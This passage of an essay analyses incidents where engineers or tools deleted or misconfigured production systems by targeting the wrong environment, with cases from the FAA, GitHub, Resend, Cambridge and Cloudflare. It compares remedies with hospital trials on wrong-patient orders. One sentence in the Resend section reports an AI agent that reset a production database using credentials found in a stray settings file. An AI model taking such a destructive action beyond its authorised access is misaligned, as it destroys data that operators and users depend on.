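At the Senate hearing on 15 February, three senators described the deletion in three different ways, and Nolen corrected none of them. Cantwell said that, as she understood Nolen's testimony, someone had deleted "the wrong set of files", which suggests that the person chose the wrong files rather than the wrong database. Raphael Warnock said that the files were necessary for synchronisation, and Cynthia Lummis said that the contractors had deleted "critical code". The administrator might also have deleted the intended files on the intended machine without foreseeing the effect on the other machines. The FAA has established that the deletion was accidental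 and happened while contractors were repairing the synchronisation, but it is only a guess that anyone mistook the primary for the backup.

It is also unclear when the contractors realised what they had done. Warnock asked whether FAA staff had understood on 10 January that deleting the files could cause the outage. Nolen gave a confused answer, saying that "the Administrator", apparently meaning the database administrator, knew that the deletion was unintentional, and that the people repairing it understood the magnitude of what they had done. He did not say when. If they had known immediately, it would have been strange to switch to a backup that might contain the same deletion. The House Transportation Committee had asked when the FAA identified the malfunction and how long the system had run in error. Nolen gave neither time in his testimony a month later, and he still called the agency's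 findings preliminary.

### The FAA's remedies

The FAA told the senators in writing that one database at its recovery site now applies each change an hour late, while another still follows the live system almost immediately. Whatever causes a wrong deletion, staff have an hour to notice it and stop it from reaching the delayed database. An hour would have been more than enough at GitLab but too short at Amazon, where the engineers spent at least a couple of hours on the wrong symptoms. Whether it would have been enough for the FAA in January 2023 depends on how soon the contractors noticed the deletion.

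The agency also began to require at least two people for work on the live database, with a federal employee supervising. Nolen told Warnock that two people had been working in the system on the day of the deletion, so a second person's presence is evidently not enough. Nolen said the new rule requires the additional person to be "engaged in oversight". A supervisor can catch a wrong-environment error by checking which database the command will reach instead of relying on the operator's word.

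The FAA withdrew access from the contractors who were directly involved. When Lummis asked whether the agency would restrict the system to its own employees, Nolen said no, because the contractors who maintained it were the experts.

Amazon's remedy of requiring approval for each use of production access would probably have done little to prevent the FAA's outage. It stops people who have no reason to be on production, but the FAA's contractors were repairing the link between the live database and its backup, and would presumably have had approval to work on both. The same is true of GitLab's engineer, whose repair involved both servers.

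Cantwell was not satisfied with remedies that added people while the backups still depended on the live system. She asked for a completely separate backup that could run if the same thing happened again. The FAA's later written answers describe the delayed database, plans to merge the two notice systems into one with copies in different places, and a website, separate from the main system, where authorised staff can publish provisional notices during an outage. In January, Detroit's airport could find no substitute except a telephone number, which callers quickly overwhelmed.

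## Test runs and migrations pointed at production: GitHub, DigitalOcean and Resend

In the outages at GitHub in November 2010, DigitalOcean in April 2017 and Resend in February 2024, a tool deleted production data while engineers were working on tests or a migration. GitLab's engineer had typed the deletion himself, but these tools deleted data as a normal step of the work. They were meant for throwaway databases, and a wrong setting had connected them to the real one.

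### Tools that empty a database on purpose

Automatic tests check whether a program does what it should. If one test adds a customer and leaves the record behind, the next test may count two customers where it expects one, and fail although the program is correct. Programmers therefore reset the test database often. Burke's *A two month debugging story* describes how Shyp, a delivery company, cleared its test database between each of about 6,000 tests. The usual command for emptying tables took about 200 milliseconds, too slow to run that many times. A team trying to save that time is unlikely to accept a tool that stops to ask for confirmation before each deletion.

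GitHub, a code-hosting service, destroyed and re-created its whole test database before every test run. According to GitHub's *Today's Outage*, the engineers did this because they wanted a known starting point and because they were testing several versions of the code, which might need differently structured databases.

Developers also reset databases by hand. Under the heading "Nuke everything and start over", GitLab's *Database Debugging and Troubleshooting*, a page for its programmers, gives a command that produces an empty database in about a minute: `bundle exec rake db:reset RAILS_ENV=development`. In programs built with the web framework Rails, the environment variable `RAILS_ENV` selects a group of settings, including the database. The page lists the variable's possible values as `production`, `development` and `test`.

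Suppose that an online shop's test runner finds its database through a setting called `DATABASE_URL`. On a programmer's laptop the value is `postgres://localhost/shop_test`, and starting the tests sets off these steps:

1. The runner reads the setting and connects to the server it names.
2. It drops the database.
3. It creates a new database with the same name.
4. It creates the tables, all empty, from a description stored with the code.
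5. It runs the tests, which add invented customers and orders.

If the value is `postgres://db1.shop.internal/shop`, the runner takes the same steps on production, and none of them checks whether the data is real before deleting it. The tests may still pass, because they run as well on a newly emptied production database as on any other. PostgreSQL refuses to drop a database while other programs are connected to it, which would often protect a busy shop's database. But many tools drop the tables instead of the whole database, and MySQL, the database program that GitHub uses, allows a database to be dropped while programs are connected.

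The setting can be wrong even if nobody has just edited it. *Make it harder to ruin your database* (Palazhchenko, 2010) reported such a fault in Redmine, a project management program built with Rails. New Rails applications came with a test file containing `ENV["RAILS_ENV"] = "test"`, which always selects the test settings. Redmine's file used `||=` instead, which selects them only if the variable has no value yet. Anyone who ran the tests in a session already set to `production` would run them on production. "Good I have backups", Palazhchenko added. Six months later a Redmine developer changed the file so that it always selected the test settings.

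Laravel, another web framework, had a similar problem in 2017. It can store all its settings in one cached file to start faster, and then uses that file instead of the settings meant for tests. A new test feature also rebuilt the database automatically. A developer reported on HackerNoon that he had used the two together and dropped every table in his company's staging database, which he recovered within 20 minutes.

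### Two settings the wrong way round

In *That Time I Dropped The Production Database*, a web developer describes making this kind of error on a client's website. His team used a tool called BLT, whose command `blt sync` dropped a programmer's local database, replaced it with a copy of the production database and removed personal data from the copy.

BLT found the two databases through a settings file with two aliases, `local` and `remote`. Every programmer had their own copy of the file, and some BLT commands deleted it, so they had to recreate it every couple of months. The developer could never remember the values, so he copied them from the project's documentation. One morning, while checking the setup instructions for new colleagues, he swapped the aliases, so that `local` pointed to the production site and `remote` to his own machine.

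He then ran `blt sync`, as he had many times before. The tool dropped the "local" database, which was production, and began to copy his own empty database to the live site. It printed that it was dropping the database from `mysite.prod`. He thought this looked strange and stopped the command, but the live site was already showing the page for a new installation.

In Reason's terms, swapping the values was a slip, because the developer meant to copy them correctly. But by the time he ran the command, he held a false belief about what "local" meant. The printed name made him doubt this belief, so if the tool had printed it and waited before deleting anything, he would probably have stopped in time.

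He reported the problem to BLT's developers, whose reply he paraphrases as "err, don't do that". He then wrote a check that runs before each sync and stops it unless the target is the programmer's own machine or has a name ending in `.local`. Within a month a colleague swapped the same two values, and the check stopped the sync before it did any damage. This is one small team's experience, but it is unusually direct evidence that such a check works.

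### How the tools reached production

GitHub's outage happened on a Sunday, while an engineer was upgrading the company's continuous integration system, which runs tests automatically whenever programmers change the code. A configuration error made the tests run against production, where they destroyed and re-created the database, as they did at the start of every run. The engineer wrote GitHub's public explanation within hours but did not specify which setting was wrong.

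DigitalOcean rents out virtual servers, which it calls Droplets. According to DigitalOcean's *Update on the April 5th, 2017 Outage* (2017), an engineer had configured an automated testing process with production credentials, and the process deleted the primary database. If the process had used test credentials, the production database would normally have refused the connection or the deletion, even if the process had the wrong address. The first alerts came at 10:24 AM Eastern time, and within three minutes staff had found that the database was gone. Customers' Droplets kept running, but customers could not create or manage Droplets.

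Resend sends emails for other companies' software. On 21 February 2024, someone building a new feature ran a migration command on their own computer. The command was pointed at production and dropped every table there, according to Resend's *Detailed postmortem of the outage on February 21st* (2024). A migration normally keeps the data. Resend does not name the command, but it was probably one meant for development, which may rebuild the database from scratch when its structure doesn't match the code. AI agents also use such commands, and Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* describes an agent that reset a production database with credentials left in a stray settings file.

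At GitHub and DigitalOcean, engineers configured automatic systems that then ran unattended, so whoever made the error may not have been watching when it took effect. At Resend, a person ran the destructive command by hand and could have checked the target first, but had no particular reason to.

### Recovering the data

GitLab's engineer had deleted files directly from the disk. The database does not log such a deletion, so a healthy replica would have kept the data. But when a tool deletes data through the database program, ordinary replicas repeat the deletion, so the company needs a backup or a replica that applies changes after a delay.

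DigitalOcean had a time-delayed replica, like the database that the FAA later set to run an hour behind. If staff stop such a replica before it applies a deletion, it still holds the deleted data and a record of the changes it has not yet applied. They can then apply every change made before the deletion.

DigitalOcean began to recover from the delayed replica seven minutes after the first alert according to the text of its account, or ten according to the timeline. It lost no data, but recovery took most of the working day, and the control panel and API were down for 4 hours and 56 minutes. Backing up the delayed replica took until 11:53, and copying the backup to the primary took until 12:34. According to the timeline, the primary was ready at 13:31 and the data had been copied to the other replicas by 15:20, but the text says the primary was ready at 15:20. DigitalOcean blamed the length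 of the outage mainly on its network and planned faster connections between its database servers. A delayed replica therefore limits data loss much better than downtime, unless staff can put the replica itself into use.

In the 2010 incident, GitHub could restore only from its most recent backup. Most of the tables were small, but the "events" table, which supplied users' dashboards and profiles, was so large that it slowed the whole restore. The engineers decided to leave it out and load it gradually over the following days, so the site came back with some dashboards and profiles blank. GitHub's post doesn't state how long the outage lasted, but *When buzzwords can't save you*, a blog post written the next day, put it at several hours.

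GitHub also warned that it might have lost changes made between the backup and the deletion. It was restoring new users and repositories, but changes to the status of pull requests (proposed changes to code) might be gone. GitHub had not been storing MySQL's log, which staff could have replayed on top of the backup to recover those changes. It planned to start storing the log and to shrink the events table, which would make storing the log easier.

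Resend's backup was recent enough, but the first restore ran for six hours before staff found that the data was missing because they had chosen the wrong backup timestamp. They may have chosen a time just after the deletion, when the backup would have contained no data, but Resend does not explain how the timestamp was wrong. A second restore took another five hours and succeeded. Customers could not send email or use the dashboard from 05:01 to 17:05 UTC, about 12 hours. With the right timestamp, the outage might have been half as long.

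Resend reported a five-minute gap in the restored data, though the times it gives, 04:50:00 and 04:56:27, are nearly six and a half minutes apart. It was still trying to fill this gap when it published the report. Besides losing records, Resend accepted no requests during the outage, so its customers' programs could not send emails through it for half a day.

The web developer with the swapped aliases also restored the wrong backup. His hosting company's website listed backups a day late, so the newest one it showed was 24 hours older than the newest one on the disk. He knew this but forgot it in his panic. The site was back within about 30 minutes with day-old data and began taking new orders, so he couldn't restore again. He had to recover the missing day by hand from the correct backup and the site's logs, and lost a couple of transactions. Both he and Resend's staff had to choose a target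 again, this time a backup, under great pressure and shortly after a first error.

By 2017 GitHub had automated much of this. GitHub (2017) describes a replica in each production cluster that stays four hours behind. An engineer who has run a destructive query can type `mysql panic` in the company's chat system, which stops all the delayed replicas and alerts the database administrator on duty. The administrator can then replay the log to the point just before the error. The four-hour delay gives staff more time than the FAA's one-hour delay. A dropped database is usually obvious within minutes, so the extra time matters more for less obvious errors, such as a query that changes the wrong rows.

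GitHub also automatically restores the latest backup of each cluster on a dedicated machine, several times a day for some clusters. The restored server has to connect to the live database's stream of changes and catch up. This tests whether the backup is readable and whether GitHub correctly recorded when it was taken. It also shows how long a restore will take. GitLab lacked such tests when its backup job failed unnoticed. They would also have given Resend's staff practice with timestamps, and Resend promised to rehearse disaster recovery more often.

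Resend also promised to keep emails going out during a database outage. Its *Incident report for February 15, 2026* (2026) describes a later failure, when the database ran out of connections. The outage lasted 3 hours and 31 minutes, and most emails were late but none were lost. That is better than turning requests away for 12 hours, as in the earlier outage, but it falls short of the promise, and this time the data was not missing.

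### Keeping the tools away from production

GitHub's first plan after the outage was to "make production hosts unreachable from the testing VM", the virtual machine that ran the tests. A test runner with a production address in its settings then can't connect, and the test run ends with an error message. This is the strongest of the three companies' remedies because it protects production data regardless of the settings, the credentials or what an engineer believes, as long as nobody opens the network.

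However, the block has to cover every machine that runs tests, and some machines need to reach both systems. For example, `blt sync` copies production to a laptop. Engineers often use the same laptop to write code and investigate faults in production, so a complete block would stop part of their work.

A company can guard against these accidents by limiting what a credential allows. Resend decided that "No accessible user role should have write privileges on the production database", so its staff could still read production data but not change it. Under that rule the local migration command would have reached production but failed when it tried to change the first table. Read-only access would also have prevented the damage from `blt sync`, while still allowing the command to copy data from production. Real migrations still have to run, so a company that adopts this rule needs a separate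 release process with its own credentials, which must be kept off laptops. DigitalOcean promised more vaguely to reduce access to its primary database "for certain actions". It did not commit to removing production credentials from its tests or to separating the networks.

Another option is to remove the destructive tool from production. The British government's digital service did this after an accident on 3 June 2016, described in its *Incident Report* (2016). The team ran a platform for hosting government applications and regularly created and deleted development environments. Each environment, including production, had a web page with a control for deleting it. The pages looked identical, and team members often had several open in browser tabs. Somebody started the deletion on production, and the whole platform was down for 46 minutes. It held only test and demonstration applications,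 but users had to install them all again.

The team decided to remove the ability to run destructive programs in any permanent environment. It also planned to look into making production's pages look different, as GitLab later did with its prompts. Removing the ability is the better remedy, because nobody needs a quick way to delete production, and an engineer who picks the wrong tab then has no delete control. This is harder to do with test runners. They usually run on a separate machine and reach the database over the network, so removing them from the production servers doesn't stop them from reaching production data.

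Later versions of Rails include a check that was missing from the shop's test run. BigBinary's *Rails 5 prevents destructive action on production DB* explains that when someone first runs migrations on a production database, Rails stores the word "production" in a table there. Before running a command that would wipe the data, Rails looks for that label and stops if it finds it. In BigBinary's example, the development settings point to the production database by mistake, and Rails blocks the command. Fixing Redmine's test file would not have prevented that error, since the settings named "development" or "test" can themselves contain the wrong address. The label works even when the configuration is wrong because it is stored in the database that is about to be deleted.

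This check protects only against Rails's own commands, and an operator can turn it off with the variable `DISABLE_DATABASE_ENVIRONMENT_CHECK`, which appears in the error message. A copy of production loaded into staging, like the one GitLab made every night, also carries the label unless somebody changes it. Engineers who often see the warning on such copies may start to set the variable out of habit, or put it in a script, and the check would then no longer protect production.

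## Wrong defaults: Cambridge University in 2019 and Cloudflare in 2025

In some wrong-environment errors, the operator doesn't name a system, so the tool uses its default. In March 2019 an engineer at Cambridge University tested a restore script whose default target had changed from the test system to production, and overwrote the university's live code-hosting service with an old backup. In March 2025 engineers at Cloudflare, which runs a worldwide network for delivering and protecting websites, meant to update credentials in production but left out the option that names it, so they updated a development copy instead. The live service broke when they deleted the old credentials, which it was still using.

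### A restore script with a new default

Cambridge ran its own copy of GitLab's software for programmers across the university. Its staff introduced the service as part of a new Developer Hub, according to the University of Cambridge's *GitLab Soft Launch Meeting Notes, 16th January 2019, UIS* (2019). The service was in an "alpha" trial phase, but the university promised users snapshots and backups.

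By March the team was preparing for the next phase, which required reliable disaster recovery. Engineers had been restoring backups by improvised steps and were now automating the process. According to the University of Cambridge's *GitLab Data Loss Incident Report* (2019), a programming error during this work changed the default target from "test" to "production". The engineer who made the change did not notice the error and tested the recovery process, which restored a full backup over the live service, replacing the database, the code repositories and the stored Docker images (packaged programs that are ready to run).

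Cambridge did not publish the faulty code, but changing a single word can cause such an error. In a Bash script, for example, `TARGET=${1:-test}` means that the script uses the name typed after the command, or `test` if there is none. If someone changes the line to `TARGET=${1:-production}`, the script handles a typed name as before, but an engineer who runs `./restore.sh` without a name, as usual, now overwrites production. By Reason's test this is a mistake, because the engineer acted on a belief about the default that was true until the edit.

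### A load spike and an untrusted backup

The restore caused slow pages and 502 errors, which a web server returns when it gets no proper answer from the program behind it. An unrelated surge in load was slowing the service at the same time, so the engineers blamed the surge for both symptoms. Fewer engineers than usual were at work because of a community event for technical staff, and they were dividing their attention between the surge and the recovery test. They recognised the signs of a restore several minutes later, after dealing with the load. By then users were reporting missing data.

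The team told users the same day that it had restored the most recent nightly backup, from about midnight, and that "there is no later backup to restore from" (University of Cambridge, *Data loss incident*, 2019). A later backup did exist, from 13:54:17 UTC, about ten minutes before the last of the lost data.

The engineers had seen that a backup with a recent timestamp existed, but they did not know whether it was made before or after the restore. A backup made just after the restore would have contained the old data despite its recent date. The recovery process was still under development, and the team left the overwritten site running rather than risk further loss.

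The team took about an hour to establish that the backup was from before the accident. By then, restoring it would have deleted whatever users had added since. Cambridge also assumed that many users had begun to restore their own projects, which programmers can often do because Git, which stores the code, normally keeps a full copy on each programmer's computer. The team therefore loaded the later backup into a second copy of GitLab and asked users to find their missing data there and move it back by hand.

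The engineers' caution was reasonable given what they knew. They could have settled the question sooner by loading the backup into a test system and checking its newest entries, but that meant rerunning the restore process that had just overwritten production. The hour's delay lost them their best way to recover, because restoring the 13:54 backup immediately would have returned nearly everything to the live site.

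### What Cambridge lost

The dates in Cambridge's incident report conflict. The summary puts the restore at about 14:15 UTC on 28 March, but the impact section gives the lost data as everything from 16:09:50 on 28 March to about 14:05 on 29 March. The summary's date is almost certainly wrong, because a restore on the 28th could not have removed data added the next day, and Cambridge's first notice is from Friday 29 March.

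The start of the lost period is less clear. The team first told users it had restored a midnight backup, which would mean the live site lost about 14 hours of work. According to the later report, it lost almost 22 hours, including Thursday evening. The later figure is probably more accurate, because the team had by then investigated which backup it had restored. The second copy of GitLab contained all but about the last 11 minutes of this work, or the last 20 if the restore happened at 14:15. Little work was therefore lost permanently, but users had to do much of the recovery themselves.

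### Two remedies, and the type-the-name confirmation

By 1 April Cambridge had made two changes to its restore process. The scripts no longer have a default target, so the engineer must name one. Before the restore begins, the engineer must also type the name of the system they intend to restore, and the process stops if this differs from the name given at the start.

Either change would probably have prevented the accident. An engineer who had to name the target would have written "test". If the old default had stayed but the process had required the engineer to confirm the target by typing its name, the engineer would have typed "test", and the process would have stopped because its actual target was "production".

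The second change is a type-the-name confirmation, which makes the operator type the target's name before a destructive action goes ahead. It is useful even where the command must name a target, because that name may come from a saved command or another script that nobody has read recently. A plain "Are you sure?" would have been little use at Cambridge, since the engineer was sure. Typing the name shows which system the operator believes is the target, and the tool can check that against the real one.

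The idea is older than Cambridge's script. The small Linux program *molly-guard* (krafft, 2008) intercepts the commands that shut down or restart a computer. If the operator seems to be connected from another machine, they have to enter the computer's name before the command runs. krafft warned that the program misses some remote sessions, for example when the operator uses `screen`, which keeps sessions open, together with `sudo`, which runs commands as administrator.

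A network engineer installed molly-guard after he shut down his main server instead of a test virtual machine. In his account, *Molly-Guard* (2025), the program prompts for the machine's name without displaying it, and when he cancels, it prints a message that it won't power off `brick2`. A reader commented that the program had saved him more than once. These are anecdotes, and neither Cambridge nor krafft measured how many errors such a check stops, though hospitals have tested similar checks in trials.

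If a tool asks the operator to type the system's name but prints that name next to the question, the operator can copy it without thinking. GitLab's engineer in 2017 believed he was on `db2`, so he would probably have typed that and been refused, unless he had copied `db1` from his own shell prompt. The name must also identify the real system. The web developer who had swapped his `local` and `remote` aliases would have typed "local" and passed a check on the alias, but a check on the database's own name, which contained `prod`, would have stopped him.

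A scheduled script cannot answer a confirmation prompt. clig.dev's *Command Line Interface Guidelines* recommends that tools ask users to type the name of the target before severe actions, such as deleting an entire remote server. It also recommends accepting the name as an option, as in `--confirm="name-of-thing"`, so that scripts can still use the tool. A name written into a script shows a reader which system the script will delete, but it no longer tests which system the person running the script believes they are deleting.

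Cambridge planned three further changes. Engineers would take a full backup before any work on disaster recovery, monitoring would distinguish a load spike from a running backup process, and the team would share knowledge more widely so that one engineer would not have to handle several problems at once. Of the three, the backup rule would have helped most in March, because the team would have known it had a recent backup from before the test.

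### Cloudflare's new credentials

Cloudflare's error involved R2, a service that stores files for customers. Requests to R2 pass through a program called the R2 Gateway, which reaches the underlying storage using a credential made up of an ID and a key. Cloudflare replaces this credential regularly for security. Engineers create a new credential, give it to the Gateway, delete the old one, and then watch the service to check that the change worked.

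The Gateway is a Worker, Cloudflare's term for a program that runs on its network, and engineers manage Workers with a command-line tool called Wrangler. The production and development copies of the Gateway are separate Workers with separate credentials. Wrangler sends a change to the production copy only if the operator adds `--env production`, and otherwise sends it to the default one, which here was a development copy. On 21 March 2025 the engineers omitted the option from both `wrangler secret put`, which stores the key, and `wrangler deploy`, which put the new ID into use. Jones (2025), in *Cloudflare incident on March 21, 2025*, gives the sequence of events, in UTC:

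| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19:49 | Engineers create the new credential and keep the old one working |
| 20:19 | They run both commands without `--env` |
| 20:37 | They delete the old credential |
| 21:38 | R2 begins to fail |
| 21:45 | Alerts go off |
| 22:15 | Engineers create another new credential |
| 22:30 | They send a new credential to the Gateway, again without `--env` |
| 22:36 | They find that the credentials went to the wrong Worker |
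| 22:45 | They update the production Worker, and R2 recovers |

For 67 minutes every attempt to write a file to R2 failed, as did about 35% of attempts to read one. Fewer reads failed because Cloudflare keeps copies of often-used files in a cache in front of the storage. Operations that needed only information about files, such as listing them, still worked.

Other Cloudflare services that rely on R2 also had failures or delays. Customers could not upload images or videos, and only about 25% of requests for stored images succeeded. Logs arrived up to 70 minutes late. Cloudflare lost no data, and R2 kept every upload it had confirmed.

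### Why the team believed production had the new credential

Wrangler had run the command as the engineers typed it, on a Worker that existed, so no error alerted them. The live service was still using the old credential because the change had never reached it, so it kept running normally, which looked like success.

The deletion at 20:37 should have exposed this, but it took time to spread through the storage system, so the failures began only 61 minutes later and grew gradually. The engineers therefore suspected that the new credential was not spreading properly, and at 22:15 they created another to force the process. When this did not help, they sent a fresh credential to the Gateway to test whether the earlier one was faulty. They omitted the option again, so this credential also went to the development copy and the test did not check production. They finally found the mistake in the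 production Worker's release history.

Leaving out the option was a slip or a lapse. Deleting the old credential was a mistake, because the engineers falsely believed production no longer needed it. The small first error had created that belief, as with the web developer's swapped aliases.

Under Cloudflare's procedure, engineers also checked the service too late, after they had deleted the old credential. Before the deletion, they could not tell from the service's health which credential it was using. Jones acknowledges that they should have checked the credential directly.

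### What Cloudflare changed

Cloudflare's logs now show the last characters of the credential ID that the Gateway is using, and engineers must confirm that these match the new credential's ID before deleting the old credential. This check is the most valuable of Cloudflare's remedies because it would catch a missing option, a misspelt name or a failed installation.

Engineers must also replace credentials through Cloudflare's tool for urgent releases, which enforces the choice of environment, instead of typing Wrangler commands by hand. Cloudflare's written procedures now require at least two people to take part, which had been an unwritten standard. Jones does not say whether a second person checked the commands on 21 March. A second person may easily miss an error like this one, because the command is only missing a word.

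When Jones published the account, Cloudflare was still extending its automatic health checks to test new keys before a release. It was also adding a metric for the success rate of storage requests that bypass the cache, because the cache had hidden part of the failure.

### Why neither default is safe

Cambridge's engineer meant to work on the test system but ended up on production. Cloudflare's engineers had the opposite problem, ending up on a development copy when they meant to work on production. If a tool must have a default, the test system is the better choice. Cloudflare lost no data and fixed the problem nine minutes after finding it, whereas Cambridge's users lost hours of work from the live site. But a test default is not safe when later steps depend on the change having reached production. It also protects people only until someone changes it, as happened at Cambridge, where the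 default had been "test".

If the tools had refused to run until the operator named a target, both mistakes would have produced only an error message. Neither team's operators had named the wrong system, and there is no reason to think they would have if asked.

clig.dev's guide also gives advice that seems to favour defaults, which is to make the default right for most users, since most people won't find the right option and remember it every time. Its example is `ls`, the command that lists files, where a poor default means only a less readable list. The advice suits choices about how a tool displays its results. It suits targets badly, because the right target changes from one command to the next, and the same person may want staging in the morning and production in the afternoon.

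Naming the target every time is tedious, and people will avoid it if they can. An engineer who tires of typing `--env production` may save the whole command under a short name, which creates a private default that colleagues cannot see. Cambridge's confirmation partly guards against this because the engineer still has to type the target's name when the restore runs.

Wrangler still has a default. Cloudflare's manual page *Environments* gives one example in which the plain command `wrangler deploy` publishes to `dev.example.com` and another in which it publishes to the main site, `example.com`, depending on how the programmer has arranged the configuration file. An engineer who moved from the first project to the second and left out the environment option out of habit would put unfinished code in front of customers.

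After the outage, Cloudflare released Wrangler 4.20.1, which added a warning to ten commands, including the two its engineers had used. The warning appears when the configuration contains several environments and the operator has not named one. The commands still run, so at Cambridge a warning like this would have appeared as the restore began, too late unless the engineer stopped it at once. It would have been more useful to Cloudflare's engineers, who had 18 minutes between their first commands and the deletion.

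Operators who want the default Worker can confirm this by setting the option to an empty value, `--env=""`. clig.dev's guide advises against blank values because they can be ambiguous, and recommends a special word such as "none". A user on Answer Overflow, a site that collects programmers' support questions, tried the empty value after seeing the warning and got an error that no environment had that name. The tool seems to have read the quotation marks as part of the name.

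Wrangler can act on a database on the programmer's own computer or on a remote one, and it prompts for confirmation before some database commands. Cloudflare has also since changed it, in version 4.45.3, to show which database it will use before prompting. Until then, operators could confirm an action without knowing which database it would affect.

In November 2025 Cloudflare (2025) also introduced an environment variable, `CLOUDFLARE_ENV`, that selects the target for any Wrangler command that accepts `--env`. If an engineer sets it for a whole session, later commands use that environment without naming it, much as kubectl uses its saved context. The `--env` option overrides the variable, so `CLOUDFLARE_ENV=dev wrangler deploy --env production` deploys to production. For programs built with one of Cloudflare's plugins, Wrangler also checks that the program is being deployed to the environment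 it was built for.

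## Hospital trials of ways to prevent orders for the wrong patient

Postmortems list remedies but rarely report how well they worked, and no single company deletes its live database often enough to find out. Hospitals can measure how well remedies work against a similar mistake, because doctors regularly enter orders for drugs or tests in the wrong patient's electronic record. The order is sensible, as the first wipe of the data directory at GitLab was, but it is in the wrong record. Since 2010, researchers have tested safeguards on thousands of clinicians (doctors and other staff who may place orders), and several of these safeguards closely resemble what engineers have proposed for servers.

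### Counting the orders that clinicians take back

Hospital staff report few wrong-patient orders. Voluntary reports suggested an average of nine a year per hospital, according to *Our Impact*, Columbia University's summary of research by the physician Jason Adelman and his colleagues. Adelman's team instead used a retract-and-reorder measure, which counts the times in the order records that a clinician placed an order for one patient, canceled it within 10 minutes, and placed the same order for a different patient within the next 10.

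Researchers checked whether this pattern indicates an error by telephoning clinicians soon after it appeared and asking what had happened. *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* (Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues, 2013) reports that 170 of 223 such events, or 76%, were wrong-patient orders. Some of the rest were coincidences, as when a clinician cancels a duplicate order and then orders the same thing for the next patient. Applying the measure to the 2009 records of four hospitals gave an estimate of 5,246 wrong-patient orders, or 58 in every 100,000 orders. About one clinician in six had placed at least one.

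The telephone calls also showed why the errors happened. Earlier researchers, relying on focus groups and surveys, had blamed clicks on a neighbouring name in a list of patients. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) attributes 10.6% of the errors to such clicks and 80.6% to interruptions. Typically a clinician opens a second patient's record to deal with a question, then enters the first patient's order there by mistake. This is what Norman called a mode error, and an engineer with two terminal windows open can make the same mistake.

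The measure's one serious limitation is that it counts only the errors that clinicians notice and correct themselves, so a safeguard that made people worse at noticing errors would look like a success. Spector and colleagues argue that these near misses have the same causes as the errors that harm patients and are up to 100 times more common, which makes large trials possible. Other researchers have adopted the method. *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry* (Garrod, Fox and Rutter, 2023) found 15 papers up to 2021 that used automated searches, and retract-and-reorder was among the most common search methods.

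### Clicking to confirm and retyping

In a trial from December 2010 to June 2011, Adelman and colleagues randomly assigned 4,028 clinicians to three groups. One group worked as usual. Clinicians in the second group saw the patient's name, gender and age when they opened the order screen, and had to click once to continue. Clinicians in the third group had to type the patient's initials, gender and age before they could reach the order screen.

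The researchers compared the groups over 901,776 ordering sessions. The click reduced the odds of a retract-and-reorder event by 16% (95% confidence interval 2% to 28%), and retyping reduced them by 40% (29% to 50%). The intervals do not overlap, so retyping almost certainly worked better. The click resembles a tool that shows the target's name with the prompt "Are you sure?", while retyping resembles the type-the-name confirmation that Cambridge added to its restore script. This is the best available evidence that typing the name is worth the extra trouble. The results also suggest modest expectations, since well over half of the errors still happened even with retyping.

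A Bronx hospital later tried a similar check in its emergency department, asking for the patient's initials and year of birth. Clinicians could correct a wrong entry once, and a second wrong entry stopped the order. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) reports that near misses fell 35%, from 6.125 a week to 4. The study compared eight-week averages without a control group, and the difference was about 17 orders, so it adds a little support to the larger trial's findings.

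The Bronx team's observations are more useful than its figures. Its prompt covered about three-quarters of the screen but left the patient's name visible behind it. The team suspected that some clinicians copied the details from there, as an engineer might copy a host name from the shell prompt. But clinicians said the prompt often made them notice they had the wrong patient before they typed anything. If so, some of the benefit comes from the pause rather than the typing.

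In a study at five New York emergency departments, clinicians had to confirm the patient's identity after a compulsory delay of 2.5 seconds. According to NEJM Journal Watch, wrong-patient orders fell from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000, or 30%. That reduction is between those for the click and the retyping in Adelman's trial, though the hospitals and methods differed too much for a strict ranking.

The content of the prompt also seems to matter. Lambert (2022), in *Preventing Wrong-Drug and Wrong-Patient Errors with Indication Alerts in CPOE Systems*, tested a prompt that appeared when a clinician ordered a drug and the patient's record listed no condition that the drug treats. The clinician then had to enter one. Wrong-patient retract-and-reorder events did not change significantly. Orders that clinicians abandoned before signing and then entered for another patient rose from 156 to 276 per 100,000,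 so the prompt may have alerted some clinicians early. A comparable prompt in computing would ask why the operator wants to delete a database, and GitLab's engineer could have given a good reason while logged in to the wrong server.

### One record open, or up to four

If most errors follow a switch between records, an obvious remedy is to let clinicians open only one record at a time. The US government's 2016 guide to patient identification recommended this based on expert opinion. Adelman led a trial of this limit at a large health system in New York, reported in *Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records* (2019). From October 2015 to April 2017, 1,669 clinicians could open one record at a time and 1,687 could open up to four. The two groups placed 12.1 million orders in about 4.5 million sessions.

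The limit made no detectable difference. Wrong-patient errors occurred in 90.7 of every 100,000 sessions with the limit and 88.0 without it. One possible reason is that the two groups worked in similar ways, since clinicians who could open four records had only one open in 66.2% of their sessions. The emergency departments are a better test, because only 34.5% of the unrestricted group's sessions there had a single record open. The rates were still nearly identical, at 157.8 with the limit and 161.3 without it. The confidence interval there runs from a 17% reduction to a 20% increase, which is consistent with a small benefit but not with one as large as retyping produced.

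Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues (2026), in *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification*, reviewed the research for a revised edition of the government guide and dropped the recommendation. Several non-randomised studies had produced results consistent with the trial's. Clinicians under such limits had also reported risky workarounds, including using a colleague's login and giving verbal orders.

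A rule that engineers should keep only one terminal open has the same weaknesses. It doesn't prevent interruptions. An engineer repairing a replica needs both servers, so they would have to switch between them in one window and remember which they had logged into last. Someone in a hurry would probably open a second window on another computer. The trial does not prove that the rule is useless for servers, but a team that adopts it should expect little benefit.

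### Photographs and more distinctive names

Paper records differed in thickness and handwriting, which helped doctors notice when they had picked up the wrong one. Lambert points out that electronic records have lost most of these cues. A photograph of the patient at the top of the screen restores a visual cue without interrupting anyone.

*Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* (Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues, 2020) examined 2,558,746 orders at a Boston emergency department between July 2017 and June 2019. The record displayed the patient's photograph for 23% of the orders. The rate of wrong-patient errors was 133 per 100,000 orders with a photograph and 186 without one. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, clinicians and shifts, the odds of an error were 43% lower with a photograph.

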